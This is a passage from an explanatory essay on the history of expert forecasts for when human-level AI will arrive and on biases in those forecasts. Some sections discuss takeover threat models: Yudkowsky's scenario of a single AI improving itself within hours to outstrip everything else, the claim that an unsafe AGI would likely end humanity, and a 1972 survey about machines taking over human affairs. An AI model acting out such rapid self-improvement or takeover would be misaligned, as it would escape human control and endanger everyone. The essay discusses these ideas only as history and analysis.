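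Hanson kept asking experts he met the same question. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, while Boi Faltings said machines had already been better than humans at solving constraint problems twenty years earlier. Hanson's calculation assumes a constant pace, which some of the later answers cast doubt on. In 2016 Henry Kautz said progress in language had noticeably accelerated over the previous five years, and Jeff Legault said the same of robotics.

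Starting in 2008, Hanson also had a long debate with Yudkowsky, though not mainly about dates. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and neither was sure when. Yudkowsky said, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Hanson thought the first human-level machines were slightly more likely to be emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers, so he could expect machine intelligence within a century while still thinking programmers were centuries away from writing it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he estimated about a century with emulations and two to four centuries without them.

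Yudkowsky and Hanson argued mostly about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI might improve itself so much within weeks or hours that it became far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson explained how this affects the dates. If human-level AI needs one big breakthrough, and the average wait for it is 200 years, it has about a half-percent chance of arriving next year. Hanson called that "pretty high" and accepted that it could justify preparing immediately. But he thought innovation mostly consists of many small advances, in which case the fast and slow ones tend to cancel out. If human-level AI requires 100 advances in a row, each taking two years on average, the average total is still 200 years. But the actual total will usually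 be within about 20 years of that, and the chance of finishing in the next five years is practically zero.

Hanson thought it was too early to work on AI risk, and compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. But he also told IEEE Spectrum that the economy might double every month, and that anyone without qualms about a change that big wasn't "paying attention".

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

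Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which helped fund OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, in 2008. In 2010, people influenced by the institute told him on his blog that building an AGI without a proof of its safety was essentially the same as killing everyone. He replied in an essay that also appeared on the website of the IEET, a think tank for emerging technologies.

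Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the institute's claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design was highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but saw no good argument that it probably would. He found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly. But he doubted that human values were so fragile that an AI with roughly human values would soon stop respecting them. He thought a very fast takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person.

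Goertzel also doubted that a provably safe AGI could run on any realistic computer. He preferred to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, and study their ethics. This plan requires a gradual takeoff, because otherwise there may be no time to learn from the toddlers, but it does not require AGI to be far away. He gave no date in the essay, but he expected to learn a lot from early AGIs over "the next years & decades". He and his colleagues wrote in the magazine article that the possibility of AGI "just around the corner" was no longer a fringe belief. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGIs, and about people dying of diseases that AGI might have cured.

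### Brooks's later and later dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was once unsure whether human-level AI was far away. In *I Am a Robot*, a 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, he listed four abilities an AGI would need: a two-year-old's ability to recognise objects, a four-year-old's language, a six-year-old's dexterity and an eight-year-old's social understanding. He wrote that creating a machine with all four "may take 10 years, or it may take 100". He strongly suspected that AI with thought and consciousness like ours would not arrive before 2030.

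Brooks was not afraid of a takeover even if human-level AI took only ten years. He expected machines to improve gradually and people to stay a step ahead by building the same technology into their own bodies. Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, also thought merging with AI was the best way to keep it safe.

In 2017 Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that machines recognisably as intelligent and conscious as humans were well over 100 years away. He had "no qualms at all", because nobody could imagine what the world would be like by then. In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, he recalled giving 2200 as his estimate for AGI in a survey of 18 people, whose average was 2099, and wished he had said 2300. He again argued that if AGI was so distant, nobody could say anything sensible about the threats it might pose.

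Some of this shift may come from the different targets, since the four childhood abilities are easier than full human intelligence and consciousness. But Brooks's reason for not worrying also changed. He was unworried at first because he expected humans to merge with machines, and only later because he had become confident that AGI was more than a century away.

### Four combinations of date and concern

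In the table below, a date is "near" if the person thought human-level AI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Concern is "high" if the person treated AI as a serious threat to human survival.

| | High concern | Low concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Near date** | Shane Legg (2028), Eliezer Yudkowsky (about 2035) | Abram Demski (2027), Ben Goertzel (no exact date) |
| **Far date** | Carl Shulman (2083) | Michael Littman (2062), Rodney Brooks (2200 or later) |

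Hanson belongs with Littman and Brooks, but the fit is imperfect because he expected an enormous change and mainly objected to preparing for it so early. Like Shulman, a commenter on Kruel's interview with Schmidhuber expected AI late but accepted the Singularity Institute's basic argument, and had given the institute money. The commenter's median estimate was 2150. They estimated that AI needed three to seven more innovations as fundamental as information theory, and such innovations seemed to occur about once every 25 years.

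The table shows that all four combinations existed, but not how common each one was. Measuring that would require a representative sample of researchers who answered both questions, and the early surveys are poorly suited to this. Open Philanthropy reviewed them and found that most had questioned AGI enthusiasts, people who mostly weren't AI scientists, or whoever happened to be available. People who dismissed the risk may well have been more likely to expect human-level AI later. The AI@50 poll suggests that many academics thought it was more than fifty years away or impossible, and someone who thinks it is impossible has no reason to fear it.

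Among people who thought about the risk in any detail, though, most of the dispute was about what would happen after human-level AI arrived. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could have agreed on a year and still disagreed about whether AGI would probably kill everyone. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a wide range of dates but argued for years about the speed of takeoff. Nilsson expected a fast takeoff but put the chance of extinction this century at one in 10,000.

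Expected dates mattered more to when work should start. Plaisted could leave the problem for later because AI seemed so difficult, and Hanson thought people closer to the event would understand it better and have more resources. Both positions would be much harder to defend if human-level AI were ten years away. Goertzel's position would hardly change, because he was already trying to build human-level AI.

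## Did optimism shift the dates?

Sceptics may attribute an early date for human-level AI to optimism. "Optimism" can mean at least four things, and each would produce a different pattern in a large collection of forecasts.

Forecasters who hope human-level AI will benefit the world or themselves may think it is closer because of that hope. If so, people who expect a good result should give earlier dates than people who fear a bad one.

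A forecaster may be confident in a particular project, usually their own. If so, builders should give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people who aren't building anything, and their dates should change when the project's prospects do.

Someone who isn't hoping for human-level AI and has no AI project can still underestimate the work it requires. If many people do this, their predicted dates should keep passing without human-level AI, and far more forecasts should turn out too early than too late.

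Selection can make a whole field look optimistic even if nobody in it is biased. Suppose 100 equally well-informed people expect human-level AI at dates spread evenly from one to 100 years away, and the 20 with the earliest dates become AI researchers. The median among the researchers will be about 10 years, compared with about 50 for the whole group, although nobody has changed their mind. If this happens, AI researchers should have expected early dates before they joined the field.

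### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such patterns in a Singularity Institute database. Two researchers there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with mental abilities comparable to a human's.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. Some people gave a date only for superintelligence, or for something short of human-level AI, and he used those dates unadjusted. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

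This method would turn "one month or fifty years" into a forecast of 25 years, and McCarthy's "five to 500 years" into one of about 250 years, even if the speaker was declining to forecast. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later version of the collection, gives the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years." They probably mean similar things, but the method could put their dates 50 years apart.

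The 95 predicted dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven dates fell after 2100. But many of the dates were a similar distance from the time of writing. Of the 62 predictions Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they counted as non-expert.

A cynical explanation is that this distance suits forecasters. It is close enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

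Forecasters could also have kept predicting the same wait without being biased. Someone who believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will have a median of 20 years, whether you ask in 1960 or in 2010. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs about the date look the same after time has passed. Still, decades of failure should have made most forecasters less sure that the yearly chance was so high.

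Armstrong and Sotala also looked at 15 predictions that had already failed. Because these looked about as far ahead as the rest, the two researchers concluded that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors. As AI Impacts pointed out, this argument is flawed because short forecasts fail first. Suppose that in 1990 three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012 the first two had failed, but the third could still come true. Failed forecasts should therefore tend to be shorter than those in the whole collection. If they aren't, the older forecasts probably had a different mix of lengths from the newer ones, and the resemblance is not evidence that they have the same faults.

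### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts. They repeated the claim with ÓhÉigeartaigh in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). If it were true, knowing about AI would seem to make no difference to a forecast.

The result came from a mistake with a spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that one column recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". This label was on 62 predictions, the same as the supposed number of experts. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) confirmed that a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data had led to the false conclusion.

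Some people had therefore counted as both experts and non-experts, including Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good. Brad Darrach, the journalist whose unreliable *Life* article contained the quotation that Minsky denied, counted as an expert, and Ben Goertzel as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that forecasts based only on authority were much like the others. Grace didn't find this surprising, since the date Kurzweil gives hardly depends on whether he mentions hardware trends.

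### The Maes-Garreau law

Hope might shift dates through people's wish to live long enough to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007 that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, and admitted in *The Maes-Garreau Point* that he had not checked many other predictions.

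The original evidence is secondhand. According to Brooks, Maes looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. He says the two matched every time. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that, according to Kelly, nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a strict version of the law, in which people expect human-level AI at about the end of their lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. In a looser version, most people expect AI before they die. Assuming that everyone lives to 80, Sotala found that 31 of 65 predictions, slightly fewer than half, fell within the forecaster's lifetime.

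AI Impacts found almost no relationship between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI, with a correlation of −0.017. If the law held and people placed AI near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would expect a much longer wait than a 70-year-old.

These results count against one kind of wishful thinking but don't rule out others. Human-level AI would not directly save anyone from dying, whereas copying a mind into a computer might, so Maes could have been right about her group even if the law fails here. AI Impacts suggested a more direct test of whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Hope isn't necessary for an early date, since Legg and Yudkowsky both gave one while treating AI as a serious danger.

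### Who joins the field and who speaks up

The groups look quite different when sorted by profession. AI Impacts sorted them this way in its version of the database, which it had cut to 65 predictions, mainly by removing duplicates, survey results and biased data. The medians below come from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. The percentages come from Armstrong, who redid his analysis after Grace found the mistake.

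| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share expecting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share expecting AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The medians since 2000 rest on statements from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six other people. The last two groups are too small to say much about. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that the median date from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers, and that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher.

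Selection would produce this, because someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to work on it. The effect matters more when people from the selected groups also make most of the forecasts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of these targeted AGI researchers. Combining many such surveys doesn't remove the bias.

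People select themselves again when they decide whether to speak publicly. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 100, and publishers prefer alarming claims. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the rest may have no reason to.

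Even the people who collect forecasts can add to the optimism. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

One way to measure the effect of speaking publicly is to compare public statements with surveys, where somebody else asks the question. The AI researchers Kruel surveyed gave a median date of 2062, 11 years later than the median for AI researchers who made public statements. The AGI researchers he surveyed gave a median of 2031, two years earlier than the matching public statements. Of seven surveys, about half gave later dates than comparable statements, and the rest gave similar dates. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the bias at less than a decade.

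### Were the first AI researchers wildly optimistic?

Muehlhauser found some truth in the usual story that the founders of AI promised human-level machines within a couple of decades and then missed the deadline. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics admired. Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

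Early researchers may have been optimistic mainly because two mistaken beliefs led them to greatly underestimate the task, rather than because they were hopeful. Some thought that great chess players used the same principles as all intelligent thought, so a program that mastered chess would have solved most of the problem. Many also expected to learn how people think within a matter of years. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the Dartmouth proposal would have seemed like the most reliable estimate at the time, though it turned out to be wildly wrong.

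Some of the famous quotations sound less extreme in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual jobs, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services.

Some researchers doubted the optimists. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the Dartmouth workshop, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet on what a computer of the time could eventually do. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

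In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider gave a range much like McCarthy's. He cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines would do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He thought this would leave people about 15 years to work with computers as partners, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

The best evidence against the usual story comes from the 1972 survey. Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, organised a conference that June beside Lake Como on the social implications of machine intelligence. In April, McCarthy wrote to him that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred, the same range Muehlhauser found in the 1977 article. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes how Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. He later sent the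 same questions to the 67 computer scientists in the survey.

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is a longer wait than in almost all later surveys, where the median is usually 30 to 40 years. The questionnaire seems to have offered only five answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so people who thought 35 may have rounded up. If the people who chose 50 years actually expected dates spread evenly between 20 and 50 years away, the median would be about 42 years, which is still not wildly optimistic.

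The respondents expected a long wait for human-level AI, but many still saw a serious risk. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible. Most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

The public statements look very different. Six predictions in the database from before 1980 all gave waits shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early and late forecasters had been equally optimistic, the chance of this would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. But these six people had chosen to speak, while 63 people answered Michie's question about dates.

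Both findings can be true. The best-known founders badly underestimated the work in public, while a broader group was fairly cautious by 1972. That was 16 years after Dartmouth, long enough for some of them to have learned from failure. Nobody seems to have surveyed the field in its first decade, so we don't know whether most researchers ever shared Simon's and Minsky's optimism.

### Two builders

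Yudkowsky's predicted date for human-level AI moved closer once he believed he could build it himself, as we would expect if confidence in his own project influenced his estimate. His later writing suggests that another kind of optimism was also involved.

In December 2004 Yudkowsky told another aspiring AI developer that you can't say how difficult a problem is "unless you know exactly how to solve it". This lesson, which he said he had learned the hard way, is also a good objection to his own target dates.

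He also missed the days when he thought he could "just throw cool-seeming algorithms at the problem". By 2004 he believed that a safe AI needed a complete theory and that its designers had to understand why every part worked. By that standard, he had also underestimated the work. He recalled once believing that superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent, so his earliest dates probably came from a time when he was hopeful about the result.

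By 2013 he feared the result, had lost faith in his early approach and gave a median estimate of about 2035. All three kinds of optimism would explain why he had previously given earlier dates, and we can't separate their effects in one person's history.

In an online discussion of OpenCogPrime, the design behind his AGI project, Goertzel thought it reasonably likely that the design could lead to human-level AGI in about 3 to 10 years. But he said that, as far as he could recall, all his projections for his own work had assumed adequate funding. One earlier project, Webmind, had briefly been well funded, and the next two had not.

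He thought $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that with care and not too much bad luck, $1.5 million a year might achieve amazing results within three years. He thought volunteers might even reach the goal with no funding, though that would be particularly difficult. He had no proof that the design would work and no rigorous calculation behind the dates.

The funding condition changes what the forecast means. Suppose a builder estimates a 50% chance of success within ten years if the project is funded, and a 20% chance that it will be. The chance that the project is funded and succeeds in that time is then 10%. A listener who forgets the condition hears 50%, which is five times as high. If the funding never comes, the builder can miss the date without having been wrong.

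The condition also gives builders an easy excuse, since they can always say the funding was inadequate. Goertzel reduced this problem by naming amounts. His view of how much money would help was also unusual among AGI enthusiasts. Most participants in the AGI-09 survey thought even enormous funding would bring their dates forward by only a few years.

He was less committed to the dates than they sound. If his estimate were wrong by a factor of five, he would still consider the work about equally worthwhile. Only a factor of ten would make him think seriously about switching to something else, such as brain scanning. Five times his estimate of 3 to 10 years is 15 to 50 years, so he would have carried on even if human-level AI might take fifty years.

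### Pressures in both directions

People who warn about AI can have motives for giving late dates as well as early ones. Saying that human-level AI is close gets them more attention, because people worry more about events that will happen soon. But if the date passes, their next warning will be less convincing, so someone who expects to give warnings for decades has a reason to choose a later date or give none.

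Fundraising has often encouraged exaggeration. The AI researcher Patrick Winston told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, researchers became trapped in "ever-increasing exaggeration". But investors also need time to make a profit. The developer whom Yudkowsky answered in 2004 had written an essay about the economic value of AI, in which AI improves in stages and companies can sell products along the way. Yudkowsky objected that it left out the possibility that an AI would improve itself too quickly to leave time for those sales. An appeal to investors can therefore suggest that human-level AI will arrive soon but improve slowly afterwards.

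Fear of losing funding can also make people put off discussing the subject. Michie's conference group said that 1972 was too early to speculate about the effects of machine intelligence, but went on to speculate about them in some detail. Powell argues that the claim was disingenuous and that threats to funding were one motive for it. The mathematician James Lighthill was about to publish a report for the British government that criticised Michie's research in particular. Michie had first planned to discuss the dangers of AI, but by the time of the conference he had added its benefits.

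Embarrassment over the early forecasts probably led people to give later dates or none at all. In 1984, during a boom in commercial AI, Drew McDermott opened a panel by urging his fellow researchers to discipline themselves so that disappointed expectations would not cause an "AI winter". Muehlhauser reports that the database contained only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, all based on comparing trends in computing power with estimates of the brain's.

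Yudkowsky thought that academics had "a limited supply of daring". Someone who had used it up by saying that human-level AI was possible within thirty years could not also say that it might come in ten, or that it might kill everyone. If he was right, thirty years could be the earliest forecast that a researcher felt able to give publicly.

### Telling the explanations apart

AGI researchers may also have given early dates because they knew more. Grace worked out how each explanation should affect a graph showing what share of a group expects AI by each year. If AGI researchers underestimate how long their own projects will take, perhaps by halving every wait, their curve should look like the other AI researchers' curve squeezed towards the present. Selection should make the AGI researchers' curve look like the early part of the other researchers' curve. If AGI researchers have better information,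 they might avoid dates that informed people know to be wrong, or agree with one another more closely.

She found that all of these would produce similar graphs and that each roughly fitted the data, as one would expect with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other. AI Impacts therefore treated the gap between the groups, about two decades, as roughly the largest selection bias to expect. The real bias could be much smaller if some of the gap comes from differences in knowledge. Adding 20 years to every AGI researcher's forecast would assume that knowledge explains none of the gap.

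Following the same people for many years would help separate the two explanations. If selection explains the early dates, AGI researchers should have given early dates as students, before they chose the field. If confidence in a project explains them, the dates should move closer after researchers start building. Yudkowsky's history has signs of both, since he expected the Singularity by 2025 before he decided that he could build the AI himself.

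More recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which makes it harder to treat early dates as optimism. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

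## Why might nobody be able to give a date?

A forecaster with no bias at all might still be unable to say when human-level AI will arrive. McCarthy thought so because he believed that AI was waiting for new ideas. This is the argument behind "one month or fifty years", set out as premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-level AI depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.
2. Nobody knows how many of these ideas are missing.
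3. A missing idea may come tomorrow or in several decades, and nobody can tell which.
4. Therefore nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive, and it could take a month or fifty years.

One month remains possible only because nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and a single idea might be enough. If human-level AI needs a long series of advances, Hanson pointed out, the series is very unlikely to finish early.

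By this argument, a forecaster could also reasonably give the same answer for decades, because if the chance of success is the same every year, the expected wait stays the same. Their estimate will be badly wrong just before someone finds the last idea, but they couldn't have known that from the information they had.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky, who had stopped setting target dates long before, argued in an essay that there would be no fire alarm for AGI. He thought a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave the building. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky expected that no event before AGI itself would convince everyone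 it was close.

One of his reasons was that the date depends on what the best-informed people in the world know, while everyone else judges by how hard the problem looks to them. Someone who can't see how to build AGI may say "fifty years" whether it is fifty years away or two. He suspected that the best forecasters of past inventions were the ones who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", both decades ahead and the day before. He was praising a forecast that is almost the same as "one month or fifty years".

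He also thought researchers were misled by how difficult their current work felt. He asked on Twitter how old an achievement in neural networks has to be before one graduate student can repeat it in a week, and the most common answer was five years. On that estimate, what a researcher struggles with today is a poor guide to what will be hard in ten years.

At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would be able to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50 or 60% to 80 or 90%. A few months later, a program scored about 70%.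 Yudkowsky concluded that people who struggled to say what AI could not do in two years should not be confident about the next ten.

His question was harder than it needed to be, though. You can be sure that a toddler won't pass a calculus exam within two years without knowing the easiest exam she would fail. The panelists' silence shows that they couldn't say where the limits of AI would be, which is a good reason to doubt precise dates but a weaker reason to doubt that AGI was more than two years away.

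### Wright, Fermi and fusion

As further evidence, Yudkowsky wrote that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* quotes him confessing to this but gives no source. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly one day but not "within our lifetime". Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. The number is therefore doubtful, but in every version Wilbur was far too pessimistic.

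Wilbur Wright had just had a discouraging summer. The brothers' new glider had broken the distance record, but it produced too little lift, and they suspected that the published measurements they had relied on were wrong. Wilbur could not easily tell whether the obstacle was an error in a formula or decades of missing science.

Yudkowsky also wrote that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. The story comes from the reminiscences of another physicist, Leo Szilard, in *The Intellectual Migration*. Early in 1939 Szilard wanted Fermi to keep the idea secret, but Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

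Yudkowsky was right about Fermi's confidence, but Fermi was estimating whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits and whether those neutrons could sustain a reaction, not when a reactor would be built. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, after one afternoon's work. The first reactor ran in December 1942 (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*), nearly four years after Fermi's remark. Yudkowsky also believed that in 1940 Fermi had said nuclear power was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. That would have been a forecast of a date, but Yudkowsky had lost the reference.

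Szilard's own experience supports the argument better, because he gave up only weeks before he learned the fact he was missing. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that he thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and patented it, but could not find an element that would sustain one. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Early in January he heard that Otto Hahn had split uranium, and by the end of the month he had asked for the patent back.

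Yudkowsky also cites Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". The example is weak because, as Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out, Rutherford was speaking of what was possible with "our present knowledge".

People remember all these cases because they were surprising, and they don't retell the story of an engineer who said "fifty years" and was right. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had also called flight decades away when it really was. To find out how informative such a forecast is, you would need a list of every technology that experts have called distant, including the ones that still don't exist. If the list had 100 technologies and two of them arrived within two years of the forecast, mistakes like Wright's would be rare.

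In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no commercial power station ran on fusion. Wright and Szilard were too pessimistic and Bhabha was too optimistic, and none of them could tell at the time in which direction he was wrong. These cases support giving a wide range of dates, but they don't show that early arrivals are common.

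### Three factors and one graph

Yudkowsky made a more precise version of the argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue between himself and several forecasters. He treated the date of AGI as a product of three factors:

- how much computing power is available
- how much people know about minds and algorithms
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at any given level of knowledge

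The more people know, the less computing power they need to build AGI. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power, which is rising, reaches the amount required, which is falling. Forecasters can extrapolate the available power from a graph, but nobody has a graph of knowledge, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power a given amount of knowledge saves. Yudkowsky wrote that ignorance of any one factor is "enough to invalidate the whole prediction".

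His main example was Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to match this by about 2010 and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, so he was nearly right about the hardware but wrong about AI.

Yudkowsky thought that comparing computers with brains in this way was a mistake from the start. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to appear as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He expected them to differ just as much in how they use computation.

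### Counting the missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the risk of human extinction from AI, accepts most of the missing-ideas argument but still gives numerical estimates. He thinks AGI will probably come from combining a set of important ideas, such as probability distributions and gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. Finding such ideas takes original thinkers, and one idea often has to come before the next, so hiring more people speeds up the search only a little. He has "almost no idea" how much more people need to understand before they can build AGI.

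In 2023 he nevertheless gave AGI a 3 to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40 to 45% chance in the 45 years or so after that. His median was about 2075. He was reluctant to give these figures, partly because a single probability mixes things he has thought about with things he knows nothing about, such as how many people will be doing original research in 15 years.

If he were to build a model, he said, he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the total wait for a fixed number of events that happen one after another, if each is equally likely to happen at any moment. In this invented example, each missing idea takes ten years on average:

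| Chance of arrival within | One idea missing | Five ideas missing | Equal chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8% | almost zero | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 39% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 50 years | 99% | 56% | 78% |

The forecaster in the last column doesn't know how many ideas are missing or when any of them will come, but can still attach probabilities to "one month or fifty years". The weak point is the ten-year average, which nobody has measured either. Someone unsure about that average could mix several in the same way, which would widen the range further.

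### Cotra's biological anchors

Other forecasters think that trends do constrain the date. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made one of the most detailed attempts to show this in a 169-page report on when transformative AI would arrive. Her model is now mainly of historical interest because newer forecasts rely more on trends in what AI systems can do, but it clearly shows how such a forecast works. Scott Alexander (2022) explained the model on his blog.

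Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each carrying roughly one signal a second. Counting each signal as one operation gives 10^15 operations per second, within a plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17. She assumed AI would be ten times less efficient than the brain, so running it would take 10^16 operations per second.

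Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. Cotra made six estimates of the total that training would require with the methods of 2020, and gave each a weight:

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network that gets feedback after years | 10^36 | 15% |
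| Everything a brain computes while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| The information in the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Everything animal brains computed during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, leaving 10% outside the six estimates. The amount of computing estimated for growing up is only slightly more than OpenAI had used to train its 2020 language model GPT-3. Alexander remarked that if so little were enough, OpenAI should have reached human-level AI by accident while working on the next version.

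Cotra then asked when somebody could afford each amount of computation. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of national income.

At 2020 prices, the estimated 10^33 operations would have cost $10 quadrillion. If the computation required halves every three years, the cost falls to about $60 trillion by 2030, when the largest budget is only about $6 billion. By 2041 the cost is about $230 billion and the largest budget is about $260 billion, so somebody can afford it. If the requirement were a thousand times higher, that date would be only about a decade later, because costs fall and budgets grow so quickly.

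The full model also allowed for wide uncertainty around each estimate. Combining these estimates, Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative AI.

Changing the assumptions does not shift the result very much. When Scott Alexander changed the weights, cut the maximum budget to a tenth, and used different rates for economic growth, algorithms and prices, the median moved from 2052 to about 2065.

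But a method can give a stable answer to the wrong question. Alexander imagined a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people would build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist works out when ships will be as big as the moon. Ships double in length about every 18 years, and with a little fudging he gets 2052. He could not have learned from the trend that he needed rockets.

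Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered Yudkowsky's comparison with watts. He thought computation was a better guide because AI had improved as it used more of it. AI also seemed to have reached insect-like abilities at about the time it was using as much computation as an insect. If the same had been true of electricity use, he would have taken a forecast based on watts seriously.

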